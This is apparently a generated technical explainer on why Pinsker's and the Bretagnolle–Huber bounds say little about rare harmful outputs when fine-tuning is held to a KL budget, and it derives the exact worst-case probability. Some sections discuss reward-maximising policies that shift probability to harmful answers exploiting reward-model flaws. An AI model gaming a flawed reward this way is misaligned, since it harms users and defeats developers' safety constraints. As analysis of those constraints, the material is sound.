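# Why Pinsker's total-variation bound is vacuous for rare harmful events under a KL constraint

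## What does it mean to limit a model's KL divergence from a trusted model?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. When developers train an existing language model further, they use it to limit how much the model changes, by penalising or capping the model's KL divergence from an earlier version whose behaviour they trust. The earlier version is called the reference model, and the further-trained version is called the adapted model.

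Developers use KL limits to keep training stable and text coherent, and some researchers also rely on them for safety. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that if very bad outcomes are unlikely under the reference model, a KL limit "ensures they remain very unlikely". How far this is true depends on how unlikely the outcomes were to begin with and how tight the limit is.

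Suppose a reference model produces some harmful output, such as usable instructions for a weapon, in one response out of a billion. The developer trains the model further on user feedback and promises only that its KL divergence from the reference model will stay under a fixed budget. At a billion responses a day, the reference model produces the harmful output about once a day. An adapted model that produces it once in a thousand responses does so about a million times a day, yet a test of three hundred responses would probably not find a single case. Does the developer's promise rule out this adapted model?

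### Events and total variation distance

For a given prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses. We write Q for the reference model's distribution and P for the adapted model's. An event is any set of responses, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. The harmful output in the running example is an event that includes many differently worded responses.

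The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions. For example, suppose a model can only comply with or refuse a borderline request. If the reference model complies with probability 0.10 and the adapted model with probability 0.20, the probability of complying rises by 0.10 and the probability of refusing falls by 0.10, so the total variation distance is 0.10. With more than two possible responses, the event with the largest difference is the set of all responses that are more likely under P than under Q.

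A bound on total variation distance limits the absolute change in every event's probability by the same amount, whether the event is common or rare, so it constrains rare harms only weakly. Suppose the adapted model raises the probability of a harmful output a millionfold, from one in a billion to one in a thousand, and makes all other responses slightly less likely to compensate. The total variation distance is then just under 0.001.

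### KL divergence, measured in nats

The KL divergence compares the two distributions response by response:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence of the adapted model P from the trusted model Q is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over responses x that P produces. It is measured in nats, and one nat equals about 1.44 bits. A log ratio of one nat means that P makes the response about 2.718 times as likely as Q does.

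In the two-response example, complying contributes 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.1386 and refusing contributes 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.0942, for a total of 0.0444 nats. Individual terms can be negative, but the total cannot, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. KL divergence also depends on the order of the arguments, so exchanging P and Q in this example gives 0.0367 nats instead.

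*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, specifies that a response P never produces adds nothing to the divergence, while one that P sometimes produces and Q never does makes it infinite. The second convention gives a KL limit its only absolute guarantee, that whatever is impossible under the reference model stays impossible under any adapted model at finite KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues give this guarantee as their reason for preferring KL to total variation. It rules out little for language models, however. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that these models usually give every token in their vocabulary (the word pieces from which they build text) some probability above zero, so whole sequences become astronomically unlikely but not impossible.

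Often only one event is of interest. One can then sort all responses into two groups, those in the event and those outside it, and treat each model as a coin. If the coins land heads with probabilities q and p, their KL divergence is the binary KL divergence:

kl(q‖p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

The complying-or-refusing example already has this form, and kl(0.20‖0.10) is again 0.0444 nats. Grouping responses discards detail, which can lower the divergence but never raise it, so any upper limit on KL(P‖Q) also applies to kl(q‖p) for every event.

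### Why a large change to a rare output costs little

The KL divergence is an average over the adapted model's responses, so a response with a very large ratio P/Q adds little to it if the adapted model rarely produces that response.

In the running example, suppose the adapted model raises the probability of the harmful output from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The ratio is a million and its logarithm is 13.8 nats, but the average weights this by only 0.001, so it contributes 0.0138 nats. All other responses become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.0010, for a total of 0.0128 nats. Changing a fair coin from 50 to 58 percent heads gives almost the same KL divergence, 0.0129 nats. A developer who sees only a KL divergence of 0.013 therefore cannot tell a mild shift in a common behavior from a million-fold increase in a harmful output. A tenfold increase, to one in a hundred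 million, gives 0.000000014 nats, which no practical measurement would detect.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an approximation for a model that moves a small share α of its probability onto one output. If α is still much larger than the output's original probability, the KL divergence is about α times the logarithm of α divided by that original probability. The output's rarity therefore affects the divergence only through a logarithm, but the effect can still be large when the output is one exact string. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model (a model that scores responses) would rate highly, and the best one had a probability of about e^−1340 under the chat model Llama 2-chat. Giving that string one percent of all responses would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, compared with about 0.15 for giving one percent to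 a one-in-a-billion event. A model can therefore shift toward harm that has many ordinary wordings and stay much closer to the reference model than if it shifted the same share onto a single line of gibberish.

The same weighting means that a model can abandon a response with only a small increase in divergence. If the reference model gives some good answer a probability of one in six and the adapted model drops it altogether, the divergence can be as low as 0.18 nats. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a training problem in which the reference model produces the best answer at least one time in six. The standard training rule then drives that probability down to an exponentially small value while the average reward rises, even with a KL penalty. The penalty counteracts the decline appreciably only once the probability is close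 to zero. The paper is concerned with slow learning, and the event is a good one that becomes rare, but the example also shows that a KL penalty can allow a very large change in the probability of a particular event.

### Notation

The following symbols keep their meaning throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Q, P | reference model, adapted model | before and after further training |
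| A | the harmful event | any response with usable weapon instructions |
| p = Q(A) | original probability | 0.000000001 |
| q = P(A) | new probability | unknown |
| δ | KL budget, so that KL(P‖Q) ≤ δ | the developer's choice |

Notation varies across the literature. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* writes the binary divergence as kl(p‖q), with p in the position that q has here, while *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses a comma, kl(p, q). Kwa and colleagues write q(x) for the probability under the reference model, which is p in the table. δ also has a different meaning in much of statistics, where it is the probability that a bound fails.

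### Where KL limits come from

Neither of the two main origins of KL limits had to do with rare harm.

The older one is the trust region in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, wanted to know how far a policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions) may move in one training step without getting worse. They proved a lower bound on the new policy's expected reward, with a penalty that grows with the square of the total variation distance between old and new policy. Since the square of the total variation distance never exceeds the KL divergence, they could put KL in its place. The penalty that the theory prescribed would have made each step tiny, so they replaced it with a hard limit, KL ≤ δ. They also averaged the divergence over situations, because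 a separate limit for every situation was impractical. (Their KL has the old policy as its first argument, the reverse of the order here.)

*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) made the same conversion with a sharper bound, Pinsker's inequality, which says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses this inequality to justify a KL trust region in reinforcement learning for language models. This reasoning is sound for expected reward because expected reward is an average. When no single action can change the reward by more than a fixed amount, moving a thousandth of the probability barely shifts that average. But limiting the shift to a thousandth gives no useful assurance about an event whose total probability is a billionth.

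The other origin is learning from human feedback. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model on people's choices between texts, then trained the language model GPT-2 to score well on it. They subtracted β · ln(P/Q) from each score, an average penalty of β · KL(P‖Q). The penalty was meant to keep the outputs varied, to keep the text coherent and on topic in the writing-style tasks, and to keep the model within the range where the reward model's scores were valid. In some runs they adjusted β during training to steer the divergence towards a target, which was 8 nats in one experiment.

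The KL penalty is still in use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a typical part of training from human feedback, and Huang and colleagues describe it as widely used to stabilise training and help preserve existing behaviour. However, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on the Chinese open-weight model of that name, reports that its developers vary the strength of the penalty by domain, and that in some domains, such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none can give better results.

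More recently, KL penalties have been used explicitly for safety. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tests defences for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. One defence adds a KL penalty towards the original, presumably safe model, computed on the customer's training data. It was quite effective at suppressing the broad misbehaviour, but it also interfered with harmless learning, most clearly on an arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's. Kaczér and colleagues had expected some interference because the penalty doesn't distinguish between kinds of behaviour change. This also matters for rare harm, because a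 KL limit doesn't separately restrict dangerous outputs, and training could in principle use all of the allowed divergence to make them more likely.

### Two senses of "vacuous"

A bound is vacuous if it is true but too loose to rule out the outcomes that matter. This can happen in two ways, and fixing one may not help with the other.

An upper bound on a probability excludes nothing once it reaches 1. Pinsker's bound reaches 1 at a KL divergence of 2 nats, and this is usually what statisticians mean when they call it vacuous. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) uses the word in this sense and lists the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality as the sharper choice beyond 2 nats, since its bound stays below 1 however large the divergence grows. In work on language models, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats, and Cohen and colleagues experimented with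 budgets of 10 and 20 nats per conversation, all well past this threshold.

A bound can also be below 1 and still be far larger than the event's original probability. With a budget of 0.01 nats, far tighter than any of those, Pinsker's inequality allows any event's probability to rise by about 0.07. This is a useful limit for the borderline request, because the adapted model cannot go from complying 10 percent of the time to complying 30 percent of the time. For the harmful output, the limit is 10⁻⁹ + 0.07, about seventy million times the original probability, and an event a thousand times rarer would get practically the same limit. This is the failure that matters for rare harm, and a tighter budget is not a practical solution. To reduce the allowed increase to one in a billion, the developer would have to hold the KL divergence to 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ nats.

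Pinsker's inequality gives only an upper bound on how often an adapted model produces the harmful output. For a model within 0.01 nats of the reference model, the bound allows a rate of several percent, but no such model can reach that rate if the output is rare under the reference model.

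## How do Pinsker's and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequalities let a one-in-a-billion event reach several percent?

Pinsker's inequality and the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality both use the KL budget δ to limit total variation distance. Each therefore gives an additive bound, q ≤ p + c, where p is the event's original probability, q is its new probability, and c depends only on δ. If p is one in a billion, the bound is practically equal to c.

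### Pinsker's inequality

If KL(P‖Q) ≤ δ, then for every event

q ≤ p + √(δ/2)

Mark Pinsker published a weaker version in 1964. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, credits Kullback, Csiszár and Kemperman with independently improving the constant to its best possible value. The inequality is a general tool in statistics and information theory. KL divergence is often easy to calculate because the divergences of independent observations add up, and Pinsker's inequality converts the total into a bound on how much the probability of any event can differ between the two distributions.

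The two-outcome case carries the whole proof. The claim is that kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(q − p)². Canonne proves it with an argument from lecture notes by Yihong Wu, which runs as follows when q is larger than p:

1. Hold q fixed and define f(x) = q · ln x + (1 − q) · ln(1 − x). Subtracting f(p) from f(q) gives exactly kl(q‖p).
2. The difference f(q) − f(p) is the integral of the slope of f between p and q. The slope is q/x − (1 − q)/(1 − x), which simplifies to (q − x) / (x(1 − x)).
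3. The product x(1 − x) is never larger than 1/4, its value at x = 1/2. Replacing 1/(x(1 − x)) by 4 can therefore only make the integral smaller.
4. What remains is 4 times the integral of (q − x) from p to q. That integral is the area of a triangle with base and height q − p, so the result is 4 · (q − p)²/2 = 2(q − p)².

The result extends to a language model because grouping its responses never raises the divergence. So 2(q − p)² ≤ kl(q‖p) ≤ KL(P‖Q) ≤ δ, and solving for q gives the bound. This holds for every event, including the one whose probability changes most, so the total variation distance is at most √(δ/2).

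For the borderline request, where the adapted model complies 20 percent of the time instead of 10, the divergence is 0.0444 nats and Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.02. A developer who knew the divergence but not the new compliance rate could conclude that the rate is at most 24.9 percent, which is useful.

Step 3 loosens the bound much more for a rare event. If the probability of the harmful output rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the factor 1/(x(1 − x)) falls from about a billion to about a thousand, but the proof replaces it with 4 throughout. The inequality therefore guarantees a divergence of only 0.000002 nats, while the true divergence is 0.0128 nats, about 6,400 times as much.

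### The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality

Under the same budget, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives

q ≤ p + √(1 − e^(−δ))

Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber proved their inequality in the late 1970s, in work on estimating an unknown probability distribution from samples. They wanted to show how large an error even the best method must sometimes make. A standard way to do this is to find two distributions whose samples are so similar that no test can reliably tell them apart. This requires a bound that still works when the divergence is large, because the divergence grows with the number of samples.

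Canonne illustrates this with coins. Suppose someone must tell whether a coin is fair or lands heads 51 percent of the time, and may be wrong only once in a million attempts. Each toss contributes about 0.0002 nats of KL divergence. By Canonne's formulas, Pinsker's inequality gives a minimum of about 10,000 tosses, the point at which the divergence totals 2 nats and the bound reaches 1. Demanding an even smaller error would not raise that minimum. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a minimum of 62,000 tosses, which keeps rising as the permitted error shrinks.

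The inequality was therefore designed for total variation distances close to 1, but a developer worried about rare harm needs a bound that is precise for probabilities close to 0.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality follows from comparing two sums, where TV is the total variation distance between P and Q. Adding up the smaller of P(x) and Q(x) over all responses x gives the overlap of the two distributions, which equals 1 − TV. Adding up the larger values gives 1 + TV, so the product of the two sums is 1 − TV². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is at least the square of Σ √(P(x) · Q(x)), and by Jensen's inequality that square is at least e^(−KL(P‖Q)). Rearranging gives TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL(P‖Q))).

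Many texts use a simpler variant, with the allowance 1 − ½e^(−δ), which Canonne traces to a textbook by Alexandre Tsybakov. It is never tighter than the square-root form and is especially loose when δ is small. Even at δ = 0, where the two models are identical, it allows any probability to rise by 50 percentage points. *Fano's inequality for random variables* improves the factor ½ to about 0.69. The improved variant is tighter than the square-root form at 1 nat (75 points instead of 80), but it still allows an increase of 31 points at zero divergence.

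### The bounds for a one-in-a-billion event

With an original probability of 10⁻⁹, the three formulas give these upper limits on the new probability:

| KL budget δ (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber | Variant 1 − ½e^(−δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.2% | 3.2% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 7.1% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 31% | 55% |
| 1 | 71% | 80% | 82% |
| 2 | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| 8 | no limit | 99.98% | 99.98% |

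The original probability is too small to affect any of these figures, so the table would be the same even for an event that the reference model never produces.

At a billion responses a day, the reference model would produce the harmful output about once a day. If the adapted model is held to a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the reference model, Pinsker's inequality guarantees only that it will produce that output no more than about 71 million times a day. Lowering the limit to 0.001 nats reduces this bound to about 22 million.

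Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter bound for divergences up to about 1.6 nats, where both inequalities allow an increase of 89 percentage points. Below that point, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is looser by a factor of at most √2. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), which studies how well trained models perform on new data, omits the Bretagnolle–Huber version of several results because their divergences cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In a more general setting, the divergences could reach three times that, and Bretagnolle–Huber could give the tighter bound.

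*Retroactive Advantage Correction* (2026), a paper on delays in learning from human feedback, uses the smaller of Pinsker's bound and the variant with ½. In its simulations, the true distance never exceeded this combined bound, but at small divergences the bound was about ten times too large.

For rare harm, switching to the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality fixes only the first sense of "vacuous", in which the bound reaches 1. At 8 nats, it guarantees that the adapted model produces the harmful output in at most 99.98 percent of its responses. At small KL budgets, where the second sense matters, it allows a higher rate of harmful output than Pinsker's inequality does.

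### Why the allowance ignores rarity

Both inequalities bound total variation distance, which is the largest change in any event's probability. The bound must therefore be large enough for the event whose probability can change most within the KL budget, which is always a fairly common event. The inequalities then allow the same change for every other event, including very rare ones.

A sharper formula of the same kind would not help. Koolen (2020), in *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound*, derived the tightest bound on total variation distance that uses only the KL divergence. He reduced the problem to two outcomes, as in the proof of Pinsker's inequality, then found the two probabilities furthest apart within a given KL budget. At 1 nat his bound is 66 percentage points, compared with Pinsker's 71. An event whose probability rises from about 25 to about 92 percent reaches this bound.

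At 0.01 nats, Koolen's limit and Pinsker's agree to three digits, at 7.07 points. A pair of models reaches this limit on an event whose probability rises from about 48 to about 55 percent, so no valid bound that uses only the KL divergence can be lower. Such a bound must therefore also allow a one-in-a-billion harmful output to rise by 7.07 points. A tighter bound has to depend on p as well. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* notes that, for estimating error rates, the binary KL divergence is always at least as tight as Pinsker's simplification of it, and much tighter for small probabilities.

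The square root makes the problem worse. It comes from the shape of the binary KL divergence near its minimum. When q equals p, the divergence is zero and so is its slope, so the first thing that matters as q moves away is the curvature. *Fano's inequality for random variables* gives the curvature as one over the product of the event's probability and its complement, which is 1/(p(1 − p)) at the starting point. For small changes, this means

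kl(q‖p) ≈ (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

For a small change in an event's probability from p to q, the KL divergence is approximately (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so the change that a KL budget allows grows with the square root of the budget. At p = 1/2 the approximation becomes 2(q − p)², which is Pinsker's lower bound on the divergence. At p = 10⁻⁹ the coefficient is 500 million instead of 2, but the approximation then holds only while the change is much smaller than p.

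Pinsker's inequality uses the coefficient 2 for every event, so cutting the budget a hundredfold reduces the allowance only tenfold. Suppose a developer would accept the harmful output at a rate of one in a million, a thousand times its original rate. To guarantee this through Pinsker's inequality, √(δ/2) must be no more than about 10⁻⁶, so δ must be no more than about 2 × 10⁻¹² nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality requires δ to be about half that.

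Such a budget would make further training pointless, because it would keep the probability of every behaviour, harmful or useful, within 10⁻⁶ of its original value. Even a test of tens of thousands of responses would be very unlikely to show any difference between the two models. The budget is also far stricter than the goal requires. Raising the probability of the harmful output from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ produces a divergence of at least 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats, about three million times the budget derived from Pinsker's inequality.

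### Where Pinsker's inequality is accurate

Pinsker's inequality is very accurate for common behaviour. Suppose the reference model complies with some borderline request half the time, and the developer allows a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the adapted model to complying at most 57.1 percent of the time, and solving kl(q‖0.5) = 0.01 exactly gives the same limit to one decimal place. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a looser limit of 60 percent.

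Canonne uses the same kind of example to show that nobody can improve the constant in Pinsker's inequality. He compares a fair coin with one whose chance of heads is higher by a small amount ε. The total variation distance is ε, and the KL divergence is ½ ln(1/(1 − 4ε²)), which is close to 2ε². With a smaller constant, the inequality would be false for these two coins when ε is small enough.

A developer can therefore use Pinsker's inequality with some confidence to check whether a model has become noticeably more talkative, agreeable or willing to answer borderline questions. The bound is loose only when the behavior's original probability is close to 0 or 1.

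### When total variation distance is the actual constraint

An adapted model can easily be constructed that raises the probability of a one-in-a-billion output to 7 percent under a total variation limit of 0.07, but a KL budget of 0.01 nats doesn't allow such an increase.

Suppose a harmful policy H, which always produces the harmful output, replaces the reference model Q in a share ε of responses. The adapted model is then the mixture (1 − ε)Q + εH. The probability of any event under the mixture differs from its probability under Q by ε times the difference between its probabilities under H and Q. That difference is at most 1, so the total variation distance between the mixture and Q is at most ε. If the harmful output has probability p under Q, it has probability (1 − ε)p + ε under the mixture. With ε = 0.07, the adapted model stays within a distance of 0.07 and produces harm in at least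 7 percent of its responses, however small p is.

Statisticians face the same problem when someone may have tampered with their data. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* considers an adversary who may change a fixed fraction of the samples in any way. The fraction alone doesn't limit the damage, since the altered samples could lie arbitrarily far from the rest. One of the paper's guarantees therefore also assumes a limit on the spread of the original data, and the guaranteed error grows in proportion to that limit.

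Cohen and colleagues prove that a system which maximises its reward under this constraint does something very similar to such a mixture. Their Theorem 2 concerns the policy with the highest expected reward within a given total variation distance of the reference policy. Any action that this policy takes with a higher probability than the reference policy does must be reward-optimal, meaning that no other action at that point leads to a higher expected reward.

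The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy gives some action more probability than the reference policy does, although a better action is available. We can move a tiny amount of that probability to the better action, followed by the best possible actions from then on. Removing the probability brings the policy closer to the reference policy by that amount, and adding it elsewhere moves the policy away by at most the same amount. The new policy still satisfies the constraint and earns a higher expected reward, so the original policy was not the best.

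Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 to a refusal, 0.9 to a helpful answer, and 1.0 to a harmful answer that exploits a flaw in its scoring. The reference model refuses 30 percent of the time, helps almost 70 percent of the time, and gives the harmful answer once in a billion responses. If total variation distance is limited to 0.07, the policy with the highest expected reward moves 7 percentage points of probability from refusals to the harmful answer and none to the helpful answer.

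This matters because the highest-scoring action isn't always the one people want. Cohen and colleagues study the case where the reward is imperfect and near-maximal reward is a sign that something has gone wrong. They stress that the result holds even when the reference policy is a perfect copy of a trusted one. A better reference model doesn't solve the problem, because the constraint doesn't account for how unlikely that model was to take the action.

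A KL limit does account for it. *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows that mixing a very small share λ of another policy into the reference model produces a KL divergence of about ½λ² times the chi-squared divergence between the two. The chi-squared divergence is the squared relative difference in probability, averaged over the reference model's outputs. If the other policy produces only harmful outputs, in the same proportions as the reference model does, the chi-squared divergence is 1/p − 1, or about a billion in the running example. For shares well below p, the KL divergence is then about 500 million times λ², the same coefficient that the curvature gave.

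For larger shares the divergence grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to the share times a logarithm. Even so, the mixture with 7 percent harm has a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from the reference model. This is 120 times a budget of 0.01 nats, so a developer who enforces that budget has already ruled the mixture out. But if the developer uses Pinsker's inequality to convert the budget into a total variation distance, the resulting bound no longer excludes it.

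## What is the largest probability that a KL budget really allows?

Under a KL budget of δ = 0.01 nats, an output that starts at a probability of p = one in a billion can rise to at most about 0.08 percent, far below the 7 percent that Pinsker's bound allows. This maximum is the value of q that solves kl(q‖p) = δ.

The same question arises in engineering, insurance and statistics. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) covers the general problem of finding the highest average loss among all distributions within a given KL divergence of a reference distribution. If a harmful response has a loss of 1 and any other response has a loss of 0, the average loss is the probability of harm.

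### Merging responses into two groups

The probability of a particular harmful response x under the adapted model P is q, the probability of any harmful response, times the share of x among P's harmful responses. Under the reference model Q it is p times the share of x among Q's harmful responses. The log ratio ln(P(x)/Q(x)) is therefore the sum of ln(q/p), which is the same for every harmful response, and the log ratio of the two shares. Harmless responses split in the same way, with 1 − q and 1 − p. Averaging over P's responses gives

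KL(P‖Q) = kl(q‖p) + q · KL(P_A‖Q_A) + (1 − q) · KL(P_B‖Q_B)

Here P_A and Q_A are the two models' distributions over harmful responses only, and P_B and Q_B are their distributions over harmless ones. A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last two terms can only lower the total. This leaves

kl(q‖p) ≤ KL(P‖Q) ≤ δ

The first inequality is a case of the data-processing inequality. *Fano's inequality for random variables* states the general result that no transformation of the data can make two distributions easier to tell apart. Sorting responses into "harmful" and "not harmful" is one such transformation.

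The same paper extends the result to graded scores. If a classifier gives each response a harmfulness score between 0 and 1, the bound holds with p and q as the average scores under the two models. To see why, imagine tossing a coin after each response, with a chance of heads equal to the score. The overall chance of heads is then the average score. The coin follows the same rule for both models, so it adds nothing to their divergence, and the original bound applies to the event "heads". A developer can therefore use the bound without drawing a sharp line between harmful and harmless responses.

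### The model that reaches the limit

The last two terms of the sum are zero when the adapted model keeps the reference model's proportions within each group. Such a model multiplies the probability of every harmful response by q/p and the probability of every harmless response by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Its KL divergence from the reference model is exactly kl(q‖p), so q can increase until kl(q‖p) equals δ.

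In the running example with a budget of 0.01 nats, every harmful response becomes about 795,000 times as likely, while every harmless response keeps 99.92 percent of its original probability. Sampling from this model is equivalent to sampling from the reference model's harmful responses with probability 0.08 percent and from its harmless responses otherwise. Almost four in five tests of 300 responses would contain no harmful response, and the harmless responses would not reveal the change because their relative frequencies are the same as before.

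This is the mixture from the discussion of total variation distance, with a harmful policy that produces harmful responses in the same proportions as the reference model.

Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021) reach the same solution from the other direction in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*. They study how likely extreme losses could be if a risk model is somewhat wrong, and apply their results to Danish fire insurance claims. They maximise the probability of a loss above a threshold, subject to a limit on the divergence. At the optimum, the ratio between an outcome's new and old probability depends only on whether the outcome lies above the threshold, so it can take just two values. The worst case uses the whole budget unless the budget is large enough to make the event certain.

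Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) give a shorter argument in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*. They start with any distribution that satisfies the budget and replace its ratios with one average inside the event and another outside it. The event keeps its new probability, and the divergence stays the same or falls, so it is enough to search among these two-ratio models. They call the problem "event inflation" and note that its answer depends on the event only through the original probability p, so the wording, length and subject of the harmful responses make no difference. Two-ratio models also appear in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of L1 balls* (2012), which looks for the smallest KL divergence between two distributions a given distance apart.

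No upper bound on q smaller than the one given by kl(q‖p) = δ follows from the KL budget and the original probability alone, because the worst-case model satisfies the budget and reaches that bound. A developer who wants a stronger guarantee has to know or enforce something else about the adapted model.

### Solving the equation

The equation has no closed-form solution, but it is easy to solve numerically. The binary KL divergence is zero at q = p. As q rises above p, the divergence grows at the rate ln(q/p) + ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is positive, until it reaches ln(1/p) at q = 1. Any budget between zero and ln(1/p) therefore has exactly one solution above p.

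A computer can find the largest allowed q by repeated halving. It starts with the interval from p to 1, calculates kl(q‖p) at the midpoint, and keeps the lower half if the result is above δ and the upper half if it is below. Thirty halvings locate q to within 10⁻⁹. Newton's method, which uses the growth rate of kl(q‖p) to choose the next guess, is faster. For p = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0.01, a first guess of 0.1 percent gives 0.0128 nats, which is 0.0028 above δ. Dividing this excess by the growth rate of 13.8 and subtracting the result from the guess gives 0.0796 percent, and one more step gives 0.0795 percent.

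Ready-made software for inverting the binary KL divergence may solve for the wrong variable. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* recommends binary search for this, but it infers an unknown true error rate from an observed one, which means fixing the first argument and solving for the second. Here we know the second argument, p, and need to solve for the first. Given p = 10⁻⁹ and a KL budget of 0.01, a routine written for the textbook's purpose returns about 1 percent, more than twelve times the correct answer.

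### The exact limits for a one-in-a-billion event

For an original probability of 10⁻⁹, the equation gives these limits:

| KL budget δ (nats) | Largest new probability | Harmful outputs per billion responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00955% | 95,500 |
| 0.01 | 0.0795% | 795,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.679% | 6.79 million |
| 1 | 5.91% | 59.1 million |
| 8 | 41.9% | 419 million |
| 10 | 51.6% | 516 million |
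| 20.7 | 100% | 1 billion |

The reference model produces one harmful output per billion responses, so the last column also shows how many times more frequent harmful outputs can become.

At 0.01 nats, Pinsker's limit of 7.1 percent is 89 times the true worst case. A developer who relied on it might reject an adapted model that is much safer than the bound suggests. Tightening the budget also reduces the worst case more than Pinsker's inequality implies. Cutting the budget from 0.1 to 0.001 nats lowers the exact limit by a factor of 71, but lowers Pinsker's limit by only a factor of ten.

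A budget of 0.01 nats is still not safe. In the running example, it allows 795,000 harmful outputs a day instead of one. It only narrowly excludes a model that produces the harmful output once in a thousand responses, because that would take at least 0.0128 nats. At the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in one experiment, the harmful output could make up two fifths of all responses.

Some systems enforce such a budget directly. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a method that reduces the risk that a language model reproduces copyrighted text. It limits how far the model's distribution may move from that of a safe model at each token. The method spreads a total budget K evenly over the maximum response length and carries any unused budget forward to later tokens. The paper proves that the distribution over whole responses then stays within K nats of the safe model, with the KL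 arguments in the same order as here. Solving kl(q‖p) = K therefore gives a valid upper limit for any event whose probability p under the safe model is known. By the table, a guarantee with K = 1 would allow a passage with probability one in a billion under the safe model to appear in up to 5.91 percent of responses.

### The budget at which harm can become certain

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response with probability p. A model that gives only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions, makes each one 1/p times as likely. The log ratio is ln(1/p) for every response it gives, so its KL divergence from the reference model is also ln(1/p). If p is one in a billion, this is 20.7 nats. Any KL budget at least that large allows the adapted model to give a harmful response every time.

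The threshold rises slowly as the event gets rarer, by 6.9 nats for each factor of a thousand. It is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event and 27.6 nats for a one-in-a-trillion event. Budgets used in experiments come close to this threshold. Cohen and colleagues tested a budget of 20 nats per conversation, which allows an event's probability to rise from one in a billion to 97 percent.

Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, study a system that must choose actions that work well even in the worst environment within a KL budget of a nominal one. They prove that once the budget reaches the logarithm of one over the smallest non-zero probability in the nominal environment, the worst environment always moves to the worst state that is possible, however unlikely that state was. The system then has to plan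 as if the worst would happen at every step. For a language model, a budget above ln(1/p) similarly removes all the protection that the low original probability gave.

### How much a rarer starting point helps

If a KL limit is too loose, the developer might try to make the reference model safer instead, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data. The next table keeps the budget at 0.01 nats and varies the probability of the harmful event under the reference model.

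| Original probability p | Largest new probability | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.1% | 1.14-fold |
| 1% | 2.70% | 2.7-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.816% | 8.2-fold |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.157% | 1,570-fold |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0795% | 795,000-fold |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0524% | 524 million-fold |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0309% | 309 trillion-fold |

For common events, lowering p helps a good deal. Going from 1 percent to one in a million reduces the worst case from 2.7 percent to 0.16 percent. After that, the gains become very small. An output with an original probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is a billion times rarer than the one in the running example, but its worst-case probability under the same budget is only 2.6 times lower.

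This is because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the increase in probability. When the harmful output goes from 10⁻⁹ to 0.0795 percent, each harmful response contributes a log ratio of 13.6 nats to the average. When it goes from 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.0309 percent, each contributes 33.4 nats. The KL budget allows fewer harmful responses in the second case, but the contribution of each is only about two and a half times as large.

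One can also fix the highest acceptable rate and ask how rare the output must have been originally. *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (2026) contains a lemma that answers this. If an adapted model reaches probability q within a budget δ, the original probability was at least

exp( −(δ + h(q)) / q ), where h(q) = −q · ln q − (1 − q) · ln(1 − q)

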